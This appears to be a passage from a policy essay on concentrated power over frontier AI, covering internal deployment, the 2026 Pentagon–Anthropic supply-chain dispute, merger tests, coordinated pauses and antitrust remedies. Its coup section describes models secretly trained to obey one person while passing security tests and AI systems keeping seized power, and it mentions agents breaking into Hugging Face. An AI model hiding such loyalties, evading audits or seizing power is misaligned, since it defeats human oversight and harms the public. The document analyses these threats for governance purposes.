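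To measure this kind of power, an authority would need to know how much computing capacity a developer reserves for itself, how long it uses each model before release, and how much of the developer's research the model does. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers give selected government agencies a safety document before internal use begins, like those they now publish at release. They also propose limiting which employees may use the model and having an internal board oversee its use. They examined more than 20 American and European laws and bills and found that most definitions of "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release, and that some expressly include internal use. Legislators may therefore need to rewrite less than the secrecy of internal deployment suggests.

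### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. People who attempt a coup normally need thousands of others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

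The paper sets out three ways this could happen:

- A head of state or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The leader of an AI company trains models to be secretly loyal to her. The models pass their security tests, the armed forces adopt them, and they later act on her orders.
- A few people have exclusive access to a model with superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design, and use it to build up their power until they can take over.

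No one has observed any of these three scenarios. They depend on AI being considerably more capable and more widely used in armed forces than it is now.

A market test would be of little use against these effects. For example, a developer with 15% of the market for military software might win a contract fairly, at a competitive price, with a secretly loyal model. By the usual measures, competition would have worked well. To detect the loyalty, an authority would have to examine the model and the people who trained it rather than the developer's prices.

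One objection is that too many people would notice a secret loyalty. Engineers would have to train it into the model, auditors might find it, and competitors' models could help expose it. Proposals to strengthen these checks include audits for secret loyalties, rules on how developers use their own models, and buying AI for critical systems from several suppliers. But automation could weaken the check that employees provide. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff could influence the board by threatening to leave because the company could not operate without them. Staff would have less influence at a company whose models did most of the research.

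Another objection is that the plotters might lose control of their own AI. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that somebody attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power and could not easily use other people to supervise them. Systems with goals of their own could then keep the power for themselves. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one would make the outcome worse for everybody. The objection is therefore a reason to doubt that a coup would succeed for its planners, but it does not make the prospect of a coup less worrying.

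The likelihood of any of this is the hardest thing to judge, because a plausible mechanism does not show how probable an outcome is. Governments could spend much effort guarding against a coup that nobody is able to attempt. Some precautions cost little, however, and an army that buys from two suppliers also protects itself against ordinary technical failures.

### Rights and private rules

People outside the market can also feel less dramatic effects. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that a powerful company's terms of service can come to resemble public rules. A developer may decide what research its model will assist, how long it keeps people's data, or when to suspend an account. Marciniak calls this private governance and considers the risk to human rights greatest when the service is important to economic or social life, the provider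 is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and the people affected have no effective way to challenge them.

Tests of market dominance measure the choices open to a supplier's customers, and can miss effects on other people. Suppose two developers each supply half a country's employers with software that screens job applications. Employers can switch between them, so possibly neither developer is dominant. But an applicant rejected by both models has no such option, and may never learn why she was rejected. A right to an explanation and a human review would help her more than a third supplier would.

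Some of the people affected do not deal with AI companies. Marciniak cites delays to housing developments in parts of London where data centres compete for electricity, and conflicts over water near data centres in Santiago, Chile. An authority would not count these residents among an AI developer's customers, even if the developer's expansion changed where they could live.

Marciniak says that concentration is not in itself a violation of human rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but does not turn every private business decision into a possible breach. His article reviews other people's research and does not estimate how much harm concentration causes. Some of his examples would also occur without concentration, since ten small data-centre companies could use as much electricity as one large one. His four conditions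 are still useful for identifying harmful dependence that involves no purchase.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026, the US Defense Department and Anthropic fought over who could set limits on the military's use of Claude. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude under an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

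In the autumn of 2025, the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that surveillance law predated AI's ability to combine large amounts of information about people. The department held that Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto.

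On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. He said that if it did not, he would either label the company a risk to the military's supply chain or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct companies' production for national defense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

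President Donald Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments that needed time to replace it. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. In early March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Until then, the government normally used this label for companies linked to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a blog post that draws on CNBC's reporting.

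#### The rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, with opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the first designation and the wider ban on contractors. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond. The statute concerned the risk that an adversary might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. She also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent, because Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security a few days before he called Anthropic a danger to it.

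On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation by two votes to one. This statute also covers the risk that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but said the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic, having trained restrictions into Claude, would do so again to block work the military considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, as she did not think the law applied to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

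The second ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

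#### Who had leverage over whom

Anthropic had less leverage over the department than the government suggested. Judge Lin found that the company could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The two restrictions were promises in a contract. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers, and within hours of the break OpenAI announced an agreement to supply it.

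Anthropic still had some leverage, because it could decide what to train into the next model and whether to supply it. The department also found Claude hard to give up. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities", and Freedom Bunker relays a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

Mythos gave Anthropic a stronger position. In April, weeks after the president had ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Mythos. News reports cited in Judge Lin's ruling said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos. The government could replace Claude with another general-purpose model, but it had few alternatives to a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's leverage therefore differed from one model to the next, even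 though its governance and its dispute with the Pentagon had not changed.

The government's power over Anthropic came from its budget, its contractors and its legal authority. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. No court has confirmed that figure. Anthropic was still able to sell its shares in November at $83 each, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day. A smaller developer that relied on defence contractors for most of its revenue might have had to give in.

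Under a market test, the Defense Department would count as a powerful buyer, which usually weighs against a finding of dominance. In this dispute, Anthropic's terms were partly meant to protect Americans from surveillance by that buyer. Those Americans were not parties to the contract, and stronger bargaining by the department would not have helped them. Measuring market shares also cannot settle whether an elected government or a company should set such limits.

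### Public-interest tests in merger law

Merger law already has some tests that do not depend on prices or competition. In the UK, ministers can intervene in media mergers to protect plurality. For broadcasting, the test is whether enough different persons control the media companies that serve an audience. The minister normally obtains a report from Ofcom, the communications regulator, before deciding whether to order a full investigation.

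This test can lead to a different decision from a competition test. In 2017, the European Commission approved 21st Century Fox's plan to buy the rest of the broadcaster Sky because it found that the deal did not threaten competition. The following year, the CMA concluded that the deal would be against the public interest because the Murdoch family, which controlled Fox and owned major British newspapers, would have too much influence over the news and the political agenda. The government was willing to allow the purchase if Sky News went to a separate owner, but Comcast outbid Fox for Sky.

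The EU Merger Regulation generally leaves the review of large mergers to the Commission, but Article 21 lets member states take their own measures to protect public security, media plurality and the rules that keep financial firms sound. A state that wants to rely on another public interest must ask the Commission first. For example, if a foreign company wanted to buy a French developer whose models the French army used, France could cite public security even if the Commission found no harm to competition.

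National security screening can often cover deals that are too small for merger law. The UK's National Security and Investment Act requires buyers in certain sensitive areas, including AI, to notify the government before they acquire more than 25% of a company. The government can also examine smaller stakes that give material influence, and purchases of assets such as source code and algorithms. These powers apply to British buyers as well as foreign ones. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews acquisitions by foreign buyers and some foreign investments that do not give control, but not purchases by Americans.

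#### Paramount and Warner

A US settlement shows how concerns about editorial control can affect an ordinary merger case. Paramount Skydance, which owns the television network CBS, agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN, for $110 billion. The US Department of Justice decided in June 2026 not to challenge the deal. But twelve state attorneys general sued in July, claiming it would harm competition in cinema films and in the licensing of cable channels, according to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026).

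The states settled in September. Paramount promised to release 30 films a year in cinemas. If it missed its targets, it would face financial penalties and might have to sell some assets. It also agreed to an independent editorial board for CBS and CNN, made up only of journalists. The purchase closed on October 6. In Britain, Paramount gave the culture secretary binding assurances on matters including the editorial independence of Channel 5 News.

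The editorial board concerns the independence of news, although the states' claims, as Skadden summarizes them, were about films and cable licences. Companies that want to close a deal may accept conditions that a court would not have ordered. If two AI developers wanted to merge, an authority could likewise ask for an independent board with power over certain releases. The board would need access to the models and protection from dismissal, or the company could ignore it as easily as it could ignore its own advisers.

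### What could carry over to AI

| Test | What it asks | What it would miss in AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK media plurality | Do enough different persons control the media? | Internal deployment, and growth without a deal |
| EU legitimate interests | Does a member state need to protect an interest such as public security? | It supplies no threshold for power over AI |
| National security screening | Would the deal put national security at risk? | The power of a developer's existing owners |
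| US supply chain law | Could a supplier sabotage or manipulate what the government buys? | Harm to anybody except the government |

Media plurality is the most useful idea because it counts the people in control instead of adding up sales. Suppose three companies offer AI assistants that people use for news, with 40%, 35% and 25% of users. If all three assistants run on one developer's model, that developer's training choices could influence the political answers every user receives. A plurality test could identify the one person or company with this influence, even though a market study of assistants would show three competitors. Ofcom already surveys where people get their news, and could also ask which assistants they use and trace each one to the developer of its model.

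Having more newspaper owners gives readers more points of view, but adding competitors is less useful for other kinds of power. If a second company becomes able to shut down a power grid, the public faces more danger. For research or military capabilities, an authority would have to consider what each developer could do as well as how many there were.

National security screening already covers AI companies, so governments could use it soonest. It would help if a hostile state tried to buy into a developer, or if a developer sold its weights to an unreliable buyer. It would not help against a founder who already controlled a developer and used its model against his own country. Screening laws, like the plurality test, also apply only when there is a transaction. Supply chain law can apply without one, which is unusual among these tests, but the appeals court's ruling against Anthropic concerned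 only the government's protection of its own systems and did not establish that Anthropic had too much power over anybody else.

### The government's own leverage

Vague public-interest tests can give a government power over the companies it is supposed to judge. In 2021, Hungary blocked an Austrian insurer from buying the Hungarian businesses of its Dutch competitor Aegon, claiming to protect its legitimate interests. In 2022, the European Commission found that Hungary had broken EU law, partly because the Commission doubted that the purchase threatened any such interest. By then, the Austrian insurer had agreed to let the Hungarian state take a 45% stake in the businesses.

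National security conditions can also become a permanent form of control. When Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, it had to give the US government a "golden share", which lets the president veto decisions such as closing certain plants or moving the headquarters. A similar share in an AI developer might let a president stop the developer from withdrawing a model from the army, or delay the release of a model that criticized him.

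In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that the appeals court's reading of a few words in a statute in the Anthropic case could have effects far beyond AI. Under that reading, a cloud company that threatened to cut off the government for not paying its bills might count as a supply chain risk, and so might a logistics contractor that refused to send its staff into a war zone without protection. Anthropic similarly argues in its request for a rehearing that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

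The majority's approach spares a court from having to guess a developer's motives. But almost every supplier can do something its customer would dislike, so a test based on ability alone needs a high threshold for harm. Otherwise, officials will be free to choose which suppliers to punish.

Procedure can limit that freedom. The statute Judge Lin applied required the defense secretary to explain in writing why less intrusive measures would not work, and the government lost partly because it failed to do so. The British plurality test normally involves an independent regulator before the minister decides. A public-interest test for AI could combine these safeguards by specifying the harm in advance, such as the loss of an essential service or control over most people's political information, and requiring an independent body to publish its evidence. Courts would also need to act quickly. Anthropic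 waited almost six months for Judge Lin's final ruling, and a developer with less money might have removed the two restrictions by then.

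## Whether dividing or restraining control makes matters better

If an authority found that one developer had too much power over deployment, it could spread that power among more developers or limit what that developer may do with it. The fourth premise in the case for borrowing legal tests is that such a remedy improves matters. Whether it does depends largely on whether people have more reason to fear a dangerous release or a harmful refusal.

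### The case for more developers, and the race

Competing developers give customers a choice. A hospital that loses access to Claude can move to ChatGPT, and if it already uses both, a technical failure at one company doesn't have to stop its work. Competitors can also check each other, because they have the skill to test each other's models and a commercial reason to publicize any faults. Outsiders would find it much harder to judge the safety claims of a developer that had no comparable competitors.

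The main argument on the other side is that competition shortens testing. The philosopher Amanda Askell and her co-authors, whom Felstead (2026) quotes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, call this a collective action problem: all the developers would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it would gain by breaking ranks. Suppose two developers each choose between six and three months of safety testing, and their profits depend on both choices:

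| | B tests for six months | B tests for three months |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for six months | A $10 billion, B $10 billion | A $4 billion, B $14 billion |
| A tests for three months | A $14 billion, B $4 billion | A $8 billion, B $8 billion |

Whatever B does, A earns $4 billion more by testing for only three months. The same is true of B, so both cut their testing short. Each then earns $8 billion instead of $10 billion, and everybody else gets models that have been tested less thoroughly.

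Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also produce a "race to the top". Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. In the example above, both developers would test for six months if cutting the tests short cost them more than $4 billion in lost staff and customers. Nobody has measured how much developers would actually lose, and Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring.

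Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence isn't worth the speedup if the safety practices at "the top" are still inadequate.

Developers have sometimes slowed down without their competitors doing the same. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while Anthropic was competing for the same customers. But no developer paused in 2023 when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, even though tens of thousands of people signed its letter. A developer may have a stronger reason to slow down after an alarming incident of its own than after a general warning.

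### The unilateralist's curse

Having more developers can make a dangerous release more likely, even if none of them is greedy or careless. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people share a goal and any one of them can take an action that affects them all. Each person estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and some estimates will be too optimistic. The person with the most optimistic estimate acts, so the group acts more often than it should.

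Suppose five developers have each built a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their judgments are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that at least one releases its model is therefore about 41%, compared with 10% for a single developer.

Developers' judgments are unlikely to be fully independent, because developers may use the same tests, hire from the same small group of researchers and read each other's safety reports. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a flaw in a shared test misleads all five developers, and that other errors are independent and bring each developer's total chance of error to 10%. The chance of at least one wrongful release falls to about 28%. If all their errors coincided, the chance would be 10%, the same as for one developer. Developers also learn from each other's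 decisions. A developer that sees four competitors hold back a similar model has good reason to doubt its own optimism.

Competition can instead raise the chance of a wrongful release. If the fear of losing customers raised each developer's chance of error from 10% to 15%, and the developers judged independently, the chance of at least one wrongful release would be 56%.

The argument reverses when the danger is a refusal. Suppose hospitals need a model that would be safe to release, and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly withholding it. The hospitals go without only if every developer makes that mistake:

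| Developers | At least one wrongly releases a dangerous model | All wrongly withhold a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |

Dividing control among developers can either reduce or increase the danger from deliberate misuse. If a developer's leader used the company's model to break into government computers, officials could use a competitor's equally good model to find the intrusion and repair the flaws, a defence they would lack under a monopoly. But if one company could do irreparable damage before anybody reacted, each new developer would be another possible attacker.

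Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the others think, for example by acting only if most of the group would. If at least three of the five developers had to approve a release, the chance of a wrongful one would fall from 41% to about 0.9%. Requiring all five to agree would make dangerous releases even less likely, but any one developer could then block a useful model. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, at least one would do so 41% of the time. Either rule would require competitors to decide together what may go on sale, which competition law generally forbids.

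### The request for an antitrust waiver

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei proposed that developers improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. His plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside each developer, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

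Amodei wrote that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The government would not have to join the companies' discussions, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports.

The legal risk of a coordinated pause comes from the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement between competitors, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as a limit on output, because the developers would be promising each other to hold back their products.

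The developers' legal risk depends on how the scheme is designed. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement. The risk is highest if the developers sign a formal contract to pause. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still keep another company's model off the market.

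Commitments, notices to competitors, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Even a court willing to weigh benefits and harms might not count safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition is good for the public. A court could treat a pause among AI developers differently. The engineers banned a whole form of competition, while a pause could apply only to models that fail a specific test, and a dangerous model could harm millions of people who never bought it. But a developer's lawyers would have to advise it to risk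 years of litigation and triple damages on that distinction.

#### Whether developers need a waiver

American competition officials have mostly replied that developers can cooperate on safety without an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concern. OpenAI agrees that it needs no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

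These replies don't settle the matter, because "safety cooperation" can mean either working together on safety or jointly slowing development. OpenAI's talks appear to concern only the first. But Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the waiver as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Developers can probably tell each other about a new jailbreak without fear of antitrust action, but they would take a much larger risk by agreeing that nobody will release a stronger model before June.

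In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signatures of malicious software, but their statement doesn't cover agreements on output or release dates. By October 2026, the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance to replace the broader guidelines withdrawn in 2024. A developer could request a business review letter, as Singh suggested for Project Glasswing.

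Legislation offers only partial protection so far. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* cites the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research ventures and can limit the damages they pay. The Act would not naturally fit an agreement to do less research. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take data. A source told Bloomberg that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. As described, the exemption would protect warnings between developers but not a joint slowdown.

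If Congress required developers to stop at certain thresholds, most of the conflict would disappear, because developers who obeyed the law would not be conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. In November, Amodei set out principles for such a law, including speed limits on AI that improves itself.

### The slowdown lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the SpaceX business that makes Grok) and Google in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

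The plaintiffs' main evidence is that OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself but object to the companies doing so together.

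The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. A court can infer one from an invitation and an acceptance, without a signed contract, so the public endorsements carried some risk. But Amodei wrote that some coordination still needed government support, which suggests he did not think the companies had already arranged it. Altman's clearest promise was to adopt embedded evaluators, which would not by itself delay a model. The July statement is also weak evidence, because American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government to act.

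The plaintiffs would also have difficulty proving harm. In November, OpenAI's subscribers got GPT-6.2 Astra, which did better on professional work than the September model. The plaintiffs could reply that they would have got something better still without an agreement, but they would need evidence of what that would have been.

The case was still at an early stage in late 2026. In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and take its dispute to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16, the judge had refused to separate the company from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling was procedural, so it does not show whether the companies broke the law.

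### The cartel charge

Critics outside the lawsuit also suspect that pacing would protect the companies that propose it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new regulation would burden start-ups much more than established developers. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not set the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, giving his personal opinion, said that a request for regulation together with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". New entrants would indeed face higher costs if every developer had to maintain a large safety department.

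Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei, replying to the general charge that regulation favours large companies, said it depends on what is in the regulation, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier developers. He also prefers a law covering every American frontier developer to a private agreement. A public law would address part of the cartel charge, because Anthropic would not be free to choose the terms. It would not address the worry that Anthropic would have more influence over the law than Cohere would.

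The form of a limit matters more to competitors than the motives behind it. Limiting how fast developers can improve their models preserves the leader's advantage, while a ceiling on capability lets competitors catch up. Suppose the leading developer's best model scores 100 on a measure of capability and a smaller competitor's scores 80. If a rule lets each improve by 10 points a year, they will score 130 and 110 after three years, and the leader will still be 20 points ahead. If the rule instead sets a ceiling of 110 until safeguards improve, then at the same pace the leader must stop after one year and the competitor can catch up in three.

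A slowdown could also increase the developers' leverage if it covered only public releases. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would widen the gap between what developers could use internally and what was available to everyone else. A pause meant to limit power would therefore have to cover internal deployment too.

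A critic can reject a private agreement and still oppose the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but does not think the AI industry should police itself.

### What a court ordered in Google's advertising case

A court that found a developer had broken competition law would probably start with rules on its conduct rather than a break-up. The best recent evidence is a September 2026 ruling on Google's advertising business. In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema had found that Google illegally monopolized the markets for the software websites use to manage their advertising space and for the exchanges that auction it. Google had tied the two products together, so websites needed one to get the full benefit of the other.

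The Justice Department and a group of states wanted Google to sell its exchange, AdX, but Brinkema refused to order a sale. According to National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*, she called a sale "incredibly messy and highly risky" and held that distrust of Google could not justify one by itself. During the trial, she had also doubted that a suitable buyer existed, since a purchase by a company like Microsoft would need its own antitrust review. Appeals could have delayed a sale for years in a market that was changing quickly.

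The legal standard was also demanding. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* explains that the government had to show a "significant causal connection" between Google's illegal conduct and its monopoly. The government could not do so, partly because Google had also gained its position lawfully.

Brinkema instead ordered Google to stop tying the products and to give competing software the same access to AdX's bids as its own software has. Websites will be able to export their data to a competitor. A monitor with access to Google's documents, employees and source code will check compliance. The rules will last six years, rather than the 15 years the government wanted. Google said it would appeal the finding that its software for websites was an illegal monopoly.

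These rules may have real effects. The government's expert estimated that ending one of Google's pricing rules would cut the exchange's fee from 20% to about 16.6%. But Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, argues that this ruling and the one on Google's search business change very little for Google's monopolies. In the search case, a different judge had ordered Google to share data with competitors but let it keep its Chrome browser.

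The obstacles to a forced sale would probably be greater for an AI developer than for Google, though the two Google rulings do not determine what a court would do. A developer that reached the frontier by lawfully training better models could argue strongly that unlawful conduct did not cause its position, and the few companies able to buy it already compete with it. Delay is a problem for any remedy. The government sued Google in January 2023, more than three and a half years before the ruling in that case, and leading AI models stay ahead for only a few months.

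### Which decisions each remedy would change

| Remedy | Decision it would change | Who would gain power |
|---|---|---|
| Separating cloud and model companies | Where a developer buys computing capacity and sells its model | The developer and other cloud companies |
| A duty to give access | Whom the developer refuses | Its competitors and customers |
| Public-utility rules | Price, terms and withdrawal | A regulator |
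| An outside veto | Release | A government or standards body |
| Embedded evaluators | None directly | The evaluators and those who read their reports |

Separating cloud companies from developers would address the kind of influence Microsoft had over OpenAI's sales. But if Microsoft had to sell its stake, Altman and his managers would still decide when to release a model, and they would have one fewer powerful partner to restrain them. The developer's leverage over hospitals would stay the same or grow. Separation would also cut developers off from some of their richest investors.

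A duty to give access would reduce leverage more directly. Brinkema's order suggests a version for AI, in which a developer that sells a legal app must offer competing apps the same model on the same terms. A developer that provides access through its API can still monitor use and stop an attacker, but it loses that ability if it has to hand over the weights. Handing over the weights creates a real competitor, but it also brings back the unilateralist's curse, because the recipient can make its own decisions about release.

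Requiring developers to let customers take their data elsewhere is a more modest measure, but it would remove some of the developers' leverage without giving any competitor or official power over the customer. A business that could move an agent's records and instructions to another developer would have less to fear from a threat to cut it off. The requirement would not help a customer who needs a capability that only one developer has.

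Public-utility rules suit a market that one developer can serve at the lowest cost, as the natural monopoly argument predicts, because adding competitors would be wasteful. A regulator could control prices, require the developer to serve all qualified customers and forbid it to withdraw a model without notice. Hospitals would be better protected from the developer's sudden decisions, but would depend on the regulator's decisions instead. Ordinary utility rules would also do little about a model that the developer never sells.

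An outside veto would apply to the release itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the versions that leading developers have proposed. Amodei wants a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block a model immediately. Hassabis prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, whose reviews would be voluntary at first. Altman proposes a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies and could deny rule-breakers access to frontier models and markets.

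An agency with a veto can reduce the unilateralist's curse without an agreement among competitors. In the earlier example, five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model. If the agency independently misses one dangerous model in five, each developer's chance of a wrongful release falls to 2%, and the chance of at least one wrongful release falls from 41% to just under 10%. The benefit would be smaller if the agency relied on the developers' own tests and missed the same dangers.

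But a veto gives leverage to whoever holds it. The government that labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk could block Anthropic's next model while approving a more obedient competitor's. Altman's version would give the United States leverage over other countries. An agency with a veto would therefore need safeguards like those of a public-interest test, including published criteria and prompt court review.

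Embedded evaluators would have employee-like access to a developer's systems and training. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would report incidents and check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Because they could see models before release, they could also reveal how a developer uses its best model internally, which most of the other remedies would not.

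Evaluators with no power to stop a model leave the developer's leverage in place, although the threat of a bad report may make the developer more careful. Their effect depends largely on who pays them and who may read their reports. The American Conservative says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm with a contract of that size would have a strong reason to keep its client happy. Banks cannot dismiss their government supervisors, and evaluators would need similar protection from developers.

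So far, developers accept evaluators voluntarily. Anthropic has begun working with them. In September 2026, the heads or senior executives of six companies signed a White House accord that calls for an independent external auditor. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, the accord is 308 words long, names no auditors, sets no deadlines and has no penalties.
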